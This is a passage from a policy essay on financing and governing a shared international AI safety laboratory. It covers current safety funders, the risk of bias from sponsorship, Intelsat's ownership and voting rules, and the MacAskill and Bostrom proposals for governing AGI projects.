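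Similar reasoning applies to companies, except that they can sell some safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product, so its developer pays for that. Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue in *We have no science of safe AI* that industry spends little on other safety work and sometimes presents gains in ability as progress in safety. They contrast AI with drugs and nuclear power, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance. But that difference is probably due more to the law than to the market. Drug companies run large safety trials because regulators will not approve a drug without them.

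One country might gain enough from the laboratory to justify paying for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues call actors in this position a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. If one of the six countries above stood to gain €900 million, it would fund the laboratory alone and the other five would benefit without paying. The United States or China could plausibly be such a country, although Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also speed up their race.

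Members could instead keep the findings to themselves and make other countries pay to see them. This would end the free riding but defeat much of the purpose, because a dangerous model released by a non-member would harm the members too. Secrecy is easier to defend for findings that also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work does this, and publishing all of it might spread abilities the laboratory would rather contain.

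### Who gives now, and how much

The largest giver by far is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Less than half of the 2025 total went to technical research, which received $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

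The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has only begun to give. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations across all causes. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved commitments of $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the foundation's tax filing. Only part of this is for safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million of grants in preparation under the programme he leads, which covers biological threats, cyber-attacks and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on this programme and on curing diseases, but has set no date.

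Public money has come in smaller amounts. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund had £15 million at its launch (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025) and £27 million by February 2026. It gave this money to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, foundations, venture investors and four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

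LawZero comes closest to the safety-only laboratory described earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded it in Montreal in June 2025. It had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its researchers want to build "Scientist AI", a system that estimates what is true and explains its reasoning but pursues no goals of its own. It could also check the actions of other AI systems. LawZero reported that a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over $35 million.

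In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. TVN24's Polish report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which are nearly equal shares. LawZero (2026) announced that the money will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. Together the two grants would be about six times what it had raised from private donors.

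The table shows how long each sum would fund the safety laboratory, which would cost about $930 million a year at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. The last two rows add up the estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of private funders that relies on best guesses and counts some money twice.

| Money | Amount | How long it would run the safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 2 weeks |
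| Coefficient Giving's technical grants, 2025 | $157 million | 9 weeks |
| Canada and Germany to LawZero | up to C$300 million | 12 weeks |
| All listed private funders, 2025 | about $550 million | 7 months |
| All listed private funders, 2026 (expected) | about $1.8 billion | 23 months |

Private donors could therefore have paid for the laboratory in 2026 but not in 2025. To do so, they would have had to stop funding nearly everyone they already support, because the totals include policy work, training and hundreds of small research groups. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That amount would cover the laboratory's costs for about nine weeks. A donor of that size could found a safety laboratory or join one, but governments would have to pay most of the cost.

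The growth is recent and may not last, because a grantmaker can cut its giving as quickly as it expands it. Coefficient Giving warned in its March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but a few months later that giving was on course to nearly triple.

### How a grant steers research

Donors influence research mainly by choosing its subject, often before any researcher has applied. Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, which he now considers one part of the task. His current view is defensible, but a laboratory that relied on the OpenAI Foundation's grants would have had to follow his change of mind. Within model safety, the foundation wants to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

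Donors also miss opportunities to fund good work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organization was slow to see that more capable models had made technical safety work more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had moved first. It also says that Good Ventures declines some good proposals, including some from certain conservative policy groups. The CEO's letter describes a related risk, that a funder with its own strategy will come to treat researchers almost like subcontractors.

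AI companies may leave outsiders the safety research that needs little compute. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that leading developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers are better suited to conceptual and exploratory work. This division is sensible while outsiders have little compute, but it means that few people outside the companies can check the companies' own experiments. A shared laboratory with 10,000 superchips could repeat many of them, at least on smaller models.

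The length of a grant limits what a laboratory can start. Coefficient Giving reports that Redwood Research, a technical laboratory in California, will receive over $70 million for two years, and that Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, will receive $68 million for three. These terms are generous for organisations that spend mostly on staff. A laboratory with its own machines would have to spend about €1.3 billion on equipment and buildings near the start. A three-year grant in equal yearly payments would deliver the money too late and run out just as the machines needed replacing.

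Renewal can matter more than the original terms, because researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to please the donor during the first. Whether they get one is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to their work. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the Alignment Project would open a second round. The institute now says on its page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. If its grant ended, a laboratory with 500 staff would have more trouble finding another funder than a doctoral student would.

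Donors are also short of staff. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for technical proposals to free its employees to recruit founders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Fast decisions suit a fast-changing field. A single large laboratory might appeal to such a donor because it could use hundreds of millions of dollars with little more staff time than a small grant takes. But if the donor later doubted the project, funding for hundreds of researchers would depend on the judgement of very few people.

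Whoever controls publication decides who learns of an unwelcome result. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 Danish drug trials from the mid-1990s. In 22 of them the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both, and another 18 contained other restrictions. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. A company that lends its model to a safety laboratory can fairly ask to see a paper before publication, in case it reveals a way to attack the model. The laboratory could allow a fixed review period, perhaps 60 days, and keep the final decision on publication.

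### When several donors are really a few

Most grantees try to protect themselves by collecting several donors. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal backers for the 2025 commitments to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. The commitments will let FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI says that having several funders protects its independence and shields it from changes in the funding climate.

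FAR.AI's five funders are connected. Coefficient Giving lists CSET among its grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. It began in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose family funds Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI still gains something from having five funders, since each has its own committee to judge the work and any one of them can disagree with the rest. But if Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt lost interest in AI safety at the same time, most of the support would be at risk.

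The field as a whole is even more concentrated. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 per cent of the listed private money in 2025 and will account for about 56 per cent in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its grantees want no more than a minority of their income from one source, so a dollar from another donor can release about a dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also helps over 20 other donors choose grants. Those donors share the cost, but they may still rely on Coefficient Giving's judgement.

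LawZero now depends on governments for funding. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Both countries' ministers responsible for AI spoke of sovereignty when they announced the funding. The data centre in Canada and the office in Berlin resemble geographical return, the space agencies' practice of spending money in the countries that contribute it. Still, two governments with different elections and budgets are a safer source of funding than one, and neither sells a rival model.

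### Donors with stakes in AI companies

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, a stake of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1 per cent fall in that value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in eight months. If the foundation funded a laboratory that found OpenAI's next model should not go on sale, the finding would reduce the foundation's wealth and perhaps the laboratory's next grant.

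Other large donors have smaller stakes. Investors in Anthropic's first major funding round, in 2021, included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic. The organisations that distribute their money gave about $475 million of the bulletin's $550 million for 2025. The shared history could affect which research looks promising to these donors, particularly research limited to making very capable AI safe, on the assumption that someone will build it. It does not make their grants suspect, since Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook and several of these people invested in Anthropic because they thought it would be more careful than its rivals.

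This dependence may grow. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, much of it presumably from AI companies' employees and early investors. Such money is plentiful when AI is advancing fast, which is when safety research is most urgent. It would shrink if regulators imposed a long pause and share prices fell, even though a pause would give researchers the time they need.

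### What studies of sponsorship found

Medicine offers the strongest evidence on how sponsors affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

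The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, so the difference must come from something those checks do not measure. For example, a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Conclusions also matched results less often in the sponsored studies. Part of the difference may not be due to bias, since companies tend to run large trials only of drugs that already look promising, but the review could not separate the two effects.

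Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly in medicine and nutrition. In the 19 that compared topics by sponsor, industry favoured work on things it could sell. Seven others used companies' internal documents and described deliberate efforts to steer whole fields towards questions that suited the companies' legal and political positions.

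The evidence on AI is newer and mostly about how much attention papers receive. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to over 11 per cent in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

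The study suggests that company-funded work can dominate what other researchers read and build on while making up a small share of all papers. It cannot show that company money distorts findings, because citations measure influence rather than accuracy, and companies may simply pick the best groups and give them more compute.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from a larger set on generative AI, to compare the research topics of five leading AI companies with those of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The paper covers company researchers rather than outside grantees, but a laboratory that took its research agenda from company donors could have the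 same gaps.

The drug results apply most directly when a safety laboratory tests a donor's own product, because the donor profits from a finding that the model is safe to release, just as a drug's sponsor profits from a favourable trial. They apply much less to basic research on how models work, where no particular answer raises anyone's sales. None of these studies examined a laboratory where several governments and donors paid and an independent board chose the projects, so the size of the effect there is unknown. I expect it to be smaller than 1.27 for basic research, but I see no reason to expect that for paid evaluations.

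### Pooled funds, endowments and peer review

In a pooled fund, donors give money to a body that distributes it to researchers. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund and stated that the money would not influence the existing selection process. This is credible for the first round because the British institute already had a queue of reviewed proposals. The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and basic science, will distribute money in a similar way, partly through an open call. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic have jointly committed $15 million to help mathematicians examine results produced by AI, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). In both cases, the companies can still decide not to give again.

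Coefficient Giving generally advises donors to give separately rather than pool their money, because a European policy group benefits from having identifiably European funders, and a conservative group from conservative ones. The identity of funders matters less to a technical laboratory, because other researchers can check its results.

A shared laboratory could also limit any one donor's share of its budget. With a limit of 20 per cent, it would need at least five donors giving about $186 million a year each. Only three of the private funders in the bulletin expect to give that much to AI safety in 2026, and all of them except Coefficient Giving would have to spend most or all of that money on this laboratory. In practice, the laboratory would need several governments as members to keep to such a limit.

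An endowment would free the laboratory from having to renew its grants. If the laboratory spent 4 per cent of its capital a year, it would need about €20 billion, or $23 billion, which is close to the total that the OpenAI Foundation intends to spend on AI resilience and disease together. A fund spent down to zero over ten years would need only about €6.6 billion if it earned 4 per cent a year. The ten-year fund seems better suited to AI, since nobody can say what a safety laboratory should be doing in 2050.

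If a donor gave the laboratory an endowment of shares in an AI company, the laboratory would acquire the conflict of interest it was trying to avoid, so it should sell the shares and invest the proceeds more broadly. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of the Wellcome drug company. It sold its shares in stages between 1986 and 1995 and now funds research from a broad portfolio.

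Independent peer review would let outside experts rather than donors choose projects. But most qualified reviewers in AI safety work for an AI company or depend on one of the donors described above, so a laboratory would have to publish reviewers' interests and bring in people from neighbouring fields. It could also ask reviewers to accept studies before anyone knows the results, as some psychology journals do. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44 per cent of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. A safety laboratory that promised to publish every evaluation it began would gain the same protection against bias from donors and from its own researchers' hopes.

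### Is enforcement the real bottleneck?

Some campaigners for an AI treaty regard the "CERN for AI" as a distraction and think the money and effort would be better spent elsewhere. They argue that the world lacks political will and enforcement rather than research. Companies already know of safety measures that they do not take because slowing down would put them behind their competitors, and another research institute would not change that. Governments are likely to fund a laboratory that tries to catch up, but it would remain behind the leading companies unless they paused. Combining a pause with a merger of the leading companies would help most, but these campaigners consider it politically infeasible. They therefore want a treaty first, and then an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

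The comparison with drugs supports part of this objection. A law that required proof of safety before release, as drug law does, could draw far more private money into AI safety research than any foundation will give. The objection is also strong against a second-tier frontier laboratory, which would add a competitor without restraining anyone.

This argument is weaker against a laboratory that does only safety research, because inspectors need something to measure. Janků and colleagues argue that there is no established science for setting an AI safety standard, and that today's tests cannot give strong assurance about advanced systems. If a treaty banned "dangerous" models, governments would be left arguing over which models those were. Even nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, rely on continuing research. Since 1977, the United States has funded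 a programme that develops instruments and methods for the IAEA.

The Montreal Protocol, which the campaigners cite as an example of agreeing first and working out the details later, also depended on research. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They moved to a complete phase-out in 1990, when the damage was better understood and substitutes were on the way. The 1987 agreement created demand for this research, which then made the stricter terms affordable.

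Negotiating a treaty and funding safety research compete for ministers' attention, even if they draw on different budgets. A government that can manage only one in the next two years should probably choose the treaty, since research findings do not bind anyone. If it can do both, it should ask the laboratory to work on what inspectors would need, such as tests that a developer cannot easily game and ways to verify how much compute a data centre has used for training. Commercial demand for such tools is small while no law requires them, so they would depend on grants.

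## Shares that pay a return and carry votes

Few finance ministries would promise in advance to pay for a frontier laboratory's second generation of machines. Its founders could instead sell shares that pay out profits and carry votes. Governments ran one large international body on these terms from 1964 to 2001.

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and operated the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Each member state invested in it, or named a telephone company or ministry to invest on its behalf, and expected the money back with a return.

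### How Intelsat paid its members

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's early history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first astronaut, but the United States was ahead in satellites for telephone and television, and it wanted a success that developing countries would notice. In 1962 Congress provided for a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. COMSAT hired other firms to build the satellites. The first was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

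Intelsat's members supplied capital as investors and paid charges for their traffic as users. In exchange they received the service, a return on their capital, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their firms could win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality, a much weaker promise than the European Space Agency's geographical return. Under the 1964 agreement (FCDO, 1966), the members jointly owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions.

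A separate operating agreement of 1971 contains the permanent financial terms. The Republic of Cyprus' law *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998) reprints it in English. A member's investment share normally equalled its share of all use, measured by the charges it owed over six months, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. A country that used a tenth of the network therefore owned a tenth of it and supplied a tenth of any new capital. Even a country that never used it had to hold 0.05 per cent. The agreement limited total capital and outstanding contracts to $500 million. The board could exceed this limit by a tenth, and anything more needed the investors' approval.

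The Intelsat agreement set no percentage for the return. The board had to keep the rate near the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk, so an investor could expect to earn about as much as a lender to a risky project. Income first covered operating costs and reserves, then repaid capital, then settled debts to members that had left, and only the remainder went towards the return. If income did not cover operating costs, the board could borrow or make the members put in more capital.

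Tying ownership to use also removed most of the members' usual reason to seek profit. Suppose a network costs $60 million a year to operate, repays $25 million of capital and pays a return of $15 million, so that its users pay $100 million in charges. A member with a tenth of the use and a tenth of the capital pays $10 million and gets $4 million back, for a net cost of $6 million. If the board doubles the return, charges rise to $115 million. The member then pays $11.5 million and gets $5.5 million back, so its net cost is still $6 million because its extra charges come back to it as return. Members could gain from high charges only if outsiders used the network or if their shares did not match their use.

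A shared AI laboratory could copy both rules. If each country's shares were proportional to its spending on the laboratory's models, the owners would have little to gain from pushing sales. If the founders classed safety research as an operating cost, the laboratory would pay for it before any investor received a return. Agreeing on what counts as safety research would be difficult.

### How Intelsat's members voted

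Votes followed investment. For the interim agreements, negotiators estimated each country's share from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (These published figures do not quite agree, since taking 17 per cent off 60.1 leaves 49.9.)

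The United States could thus decide routine matters alone and block anything. But fourteen important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed at least one European country. On satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with just Canada, Japan and Australia, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them.

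The fourteen decisions included COMSAT's pay as manager, according to the text of the 1964 agreement in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library. This was sensible, because COMSAT also cast the American votes and would otherwise have set its own fee. A shared AI laboratory that hired a company from its largest member country would need a similar rule. Forethought reports that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably mattered more in bargaining than in votes.

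In exchange for early control, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, and as it expected, it lost influence in them. The permanent agreements capped its votes at 40 per cent however much it used the network, and COMSAT gave up the management by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly could amend the agreement, but on general policy it could only give its views to the other bodies. A board whose seats depended on investment handled the daily management. The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) had warned that the board could not work well if its membership changed with every shift in use, so the negotiators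 let the board's votes change only once a year.

The Americans used their early control of Intelsat to choose its technology. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own network of medium-altitude satellites. It had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, because most traffic ran between America and Europe and its satellites needed expensive ground stations. Through Intelsat, the American government secured geostationary satellites instead, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. AT&T's technology was more mature and would probably have produced an international network sooner. Public owners can therefore choose a slower technology for reasons other than profit. Here the reasons were American influence abroad and military convenience, so the example only indirectly supports the hope that governments would slow down for safety.

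### Why the members privatised it

Intelsat lost its near-monopoly gradually, to national satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Because it had to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of use, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War removed America's political reason for supporting it. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

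A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to make sure that Intelsat kept its public-service promises. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that Intelsat rejected the agreed basis for funding ITSO and chose a much lower sum. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the contract was clearly weak in leaving the amount to negotiation "in good faith". ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) adds that the member states have lost several orbital positions held in common. Four days before stronger protection took effect, a national authority asked to give up one of them.

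The founders of an AI laboratory should expect that its members may one day want to sell it. If they leave a small safety body behind to supervise the new owners, they should fix its income by a formula the company cannot renegotiate, or pay it in advance.

### Intelsat for AGI

In the note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposes adapting the early Intelsat to AI, with nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are important to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of this would be divided equally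 and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as each new training run needed money. Companies and individuals would share in the profits but not vote.

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. The frontier laboratory budgeted earlier needs about €25 billion for equipment and buildings near the start. If countries in good standing receive their 10 per cent free and everyone else pays the same price per share, the United States would pay about €14.4 billion of this, the other eight founders €4.2 billion together, and the buyers of the last 23 per cent €6.4 billion.

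The eight would pay an average of about €500 million each, a low price for a founder's place, but they would have little influence. MacAskill gives seats on the governing board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent and have no seat. The Netherlands would be just below the threshold, at about 0.9 per cent, although it is home to ASML, whose machines currently have no substitute in making advanced chips. America's partners started with almost 40 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, when they had no comparable technology to withhold. Its partners in the new project could reasonably ask for more than 15 per cent. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the allies' stronger position to help them get better terms, though it may also slow the negotiations.

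MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to take part, since the likely alternative is a project that it controls entirely. The United States would gain a share of its allies' money and talent and a more secure supply of chips, while the allies would have a say that they would otherwise lack.

The financial incentives differ from Intelsat's, however. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment rather than a return close to the cost of borrowing, and their shares would not depend on how much they use the project. They would also agree not to train any model above 10^27 operations outside the project without its approval, which would give the project a near-monopoly. Its owners would therefore gain from every sale to an outsider. Under the draft treaty, companies worth more than $1 trillion would be invited to join. Most companies of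 that size make, buy or sell AI technology, so one company could own shares in the project, sell it chips and compete for the contract to build its models.

MacAskill also copies Intelsat's idea of starting with temporary terms. The members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. In 1964 this appealed to the Europeans because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If the United States controlled most of the first AGI, its lead might grow instead, and its allies would renegotiate from a weaker position. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may then be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

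### Could the United States reach two thirds alone?

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these decisions include which company builds the models, what limits apply to the values trained into them, when to release a model or its weights, and how to amend the treaty.

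Whether the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on how the members count non-voting shares. In the first three cases below, companies buy the whole 23 per cent.

| Shares that count towards the total | American share of the vote | Could the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares, including those of companies | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| Shares of founders and of countries in good standing | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
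| Shares of founders only | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |
| All shares, with countries buying the 23 per cent | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |

The count of 67.5 per cent is just above two thirds, so the United States would again need a partner if companies bought less than 22 of the 23 points and countries bought the rest. The founders-only count would apply if the 10 per cent for countries in good standing paid profits but carried no vote. This is plausible because MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and these countries need not be members. The United States could then act alone once companies held 12 of the 23 points.

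The two-thirds rule can produce American control or require something close to unanimity, depending on which shares count. If every share counts but only the founders vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision, and the other eight founders have 15 between them. Almost any one of them could therefore block it.

In his summary of the plan, MacAskill adds a safeguard that two thirds of the founding members must also agree. With nine founders, the United States would need five others, however the shares were counted. But the voting paragraph of his draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share, so the text is ambiguous. The summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which suggests that all shares count, but it does not explain what happens to the votes that companies cannot cast. This is better treated as a drafting problem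 than as a flaw in the idea.

Intelsat's history suggests two remedies. Its interim agreements required the American votes plus a stated share from other members, so the United States would still have needed an ally if non-voting shares had been sold. Its permanent agreement took effect only when two thirds of the member states had joined, including holders of two thirds of the investment quotas, according to a note to the treaty in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981). A laboratory could apply the same double test of countries and shares to major decisions.

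Even a clear supermajority requirement protects safety only where doing nothing is the safe option. Under MacAskill's plan, a model stays unreleased until two thirds approve it, which favours caution. But the project's policy on when to scale up its models also needs a supermajority, so a large member could block that safety policy. The United States could do so under every count in the table, because it always has more than a third of the votes. Starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions, so unless the policy restricted it, a simple majority could approve it. In that case, MacAskill's separate proposal to give the founders switches to shut down the data centres would matter most.

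### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative that needs no treaty or new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors from all over the world could buy shares in them, and governments would set the safety rules. In the version he describes most fully, a single American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including America's rivals. Any one country might be limited to a 20 per cent stake. The American government could still forbid the company to sell an unsafe product, or halt work on more capable models until the company met certain standards. The government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it.

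Such a company would be only partly a shared laboratory, because many countries could own it but one would host it and make most of its rules. Bostrom thinks the present AI industry roughly approximates his model and that governments could quickly move closer to it. He also points out that private investors would spare governments most of the cost. Intelsat itself was listed on the stock market from 2013 to 2020.

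Bostrom would partly separate votes from profits by issuing several classes of shares. In his example, each class A share carries one vote, each class B share ten and each class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy class B and class C. The company might also give class C shares to selected founders. Bostrom does not say how many shares each class should have, so the table assumes 90, 9 and 1 per cent.

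| Class | Share of the profits | Votes for every 100 shares issued | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90 | 7.6% |
| B | 9% | 90 | 7.6% |
| C | 1% | 1,000 | 84.7% |

The owners of class C shares would hold 1 per cent of all shares but cast about 85 per cent of the votes. They would keep half of the votes even if class C shrank to less than 0.2 per cent of all shares. A foreign government that bought 20 per cent of the company in class A shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but only 1.7 per cent of the votes.

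Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But in his example, a country that bought every class C share would control the company while owning 1 per cent of it, far below the 20 per cent limit. To prevent this, the founders would have to limit each country's share of the votes as well as its share of the capital.

Unequal votes might still be useful. If a trustee with a duty to protect safety held the class C shares, the company could raise nearly all its capital from ordinary investors without letting them outvote the trustee. Weak voting rights may not restrain investors in practice, though, because a company that needs more money next year has to please them anyway.

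### Would shared ownership reduce conflict?

Bostrom wants foreign owners for several reasons. Powerful people who own part of the company would lose money if a government seized it, so they would defend its independence at home and abroad. He compares this to multinational companies that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak courts. Rival governments could also buy a share of the profits and some influence instead of turning to racing or sabotage. He concedes that they might still run their own projects, but perhaps with less urgency. If it became clear that a race carried an extreme risk of disaster, a government with a stake in the leading company would find it easier to stop racing.

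Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, and he roughly estimates that worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and people in poor countries would own almost nothing either way, although charities or governments could buy shares for them. Taxes would spread the gains further, but the host country would collect most of them. At the current American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a country with a tenth of the shares would receive at most 7.9 per cent of pre-tax profits. Bostrom recognises this as a reason for other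 countries to prefer something like Intelsat.

Historical evidence only modestly supports the argument about conflict. Britain and Germany traded heavily and held property in each other's territory before 1914, but they still went to war and confiscated much of that property. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A Chinese fund considering buying a fifth of an American AI company would remember this, and might conclude that the stake would give Washington leverage over Beijing rather than the reverse.

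To address the fear of confiscation, Bostrom suggests data centres in several countries, treaties that protect investors, and technical means for a group of foreign governments to jointly halt the company's machines. These measures would make the promise more credible, but they would also bring back much of the slow negotiation that his model was supposed to avoid.

Wide ownership is therefore more likely to ease rivalry among countries that already trust one another's courts. A Dutch pension fund or the Norwegian state could buy shares with little fear of losing them, and would then have a reason to oppose a rival European project. Wide ownership would probably have little effect on China, where it would matter most.

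### What shareholding does not provide

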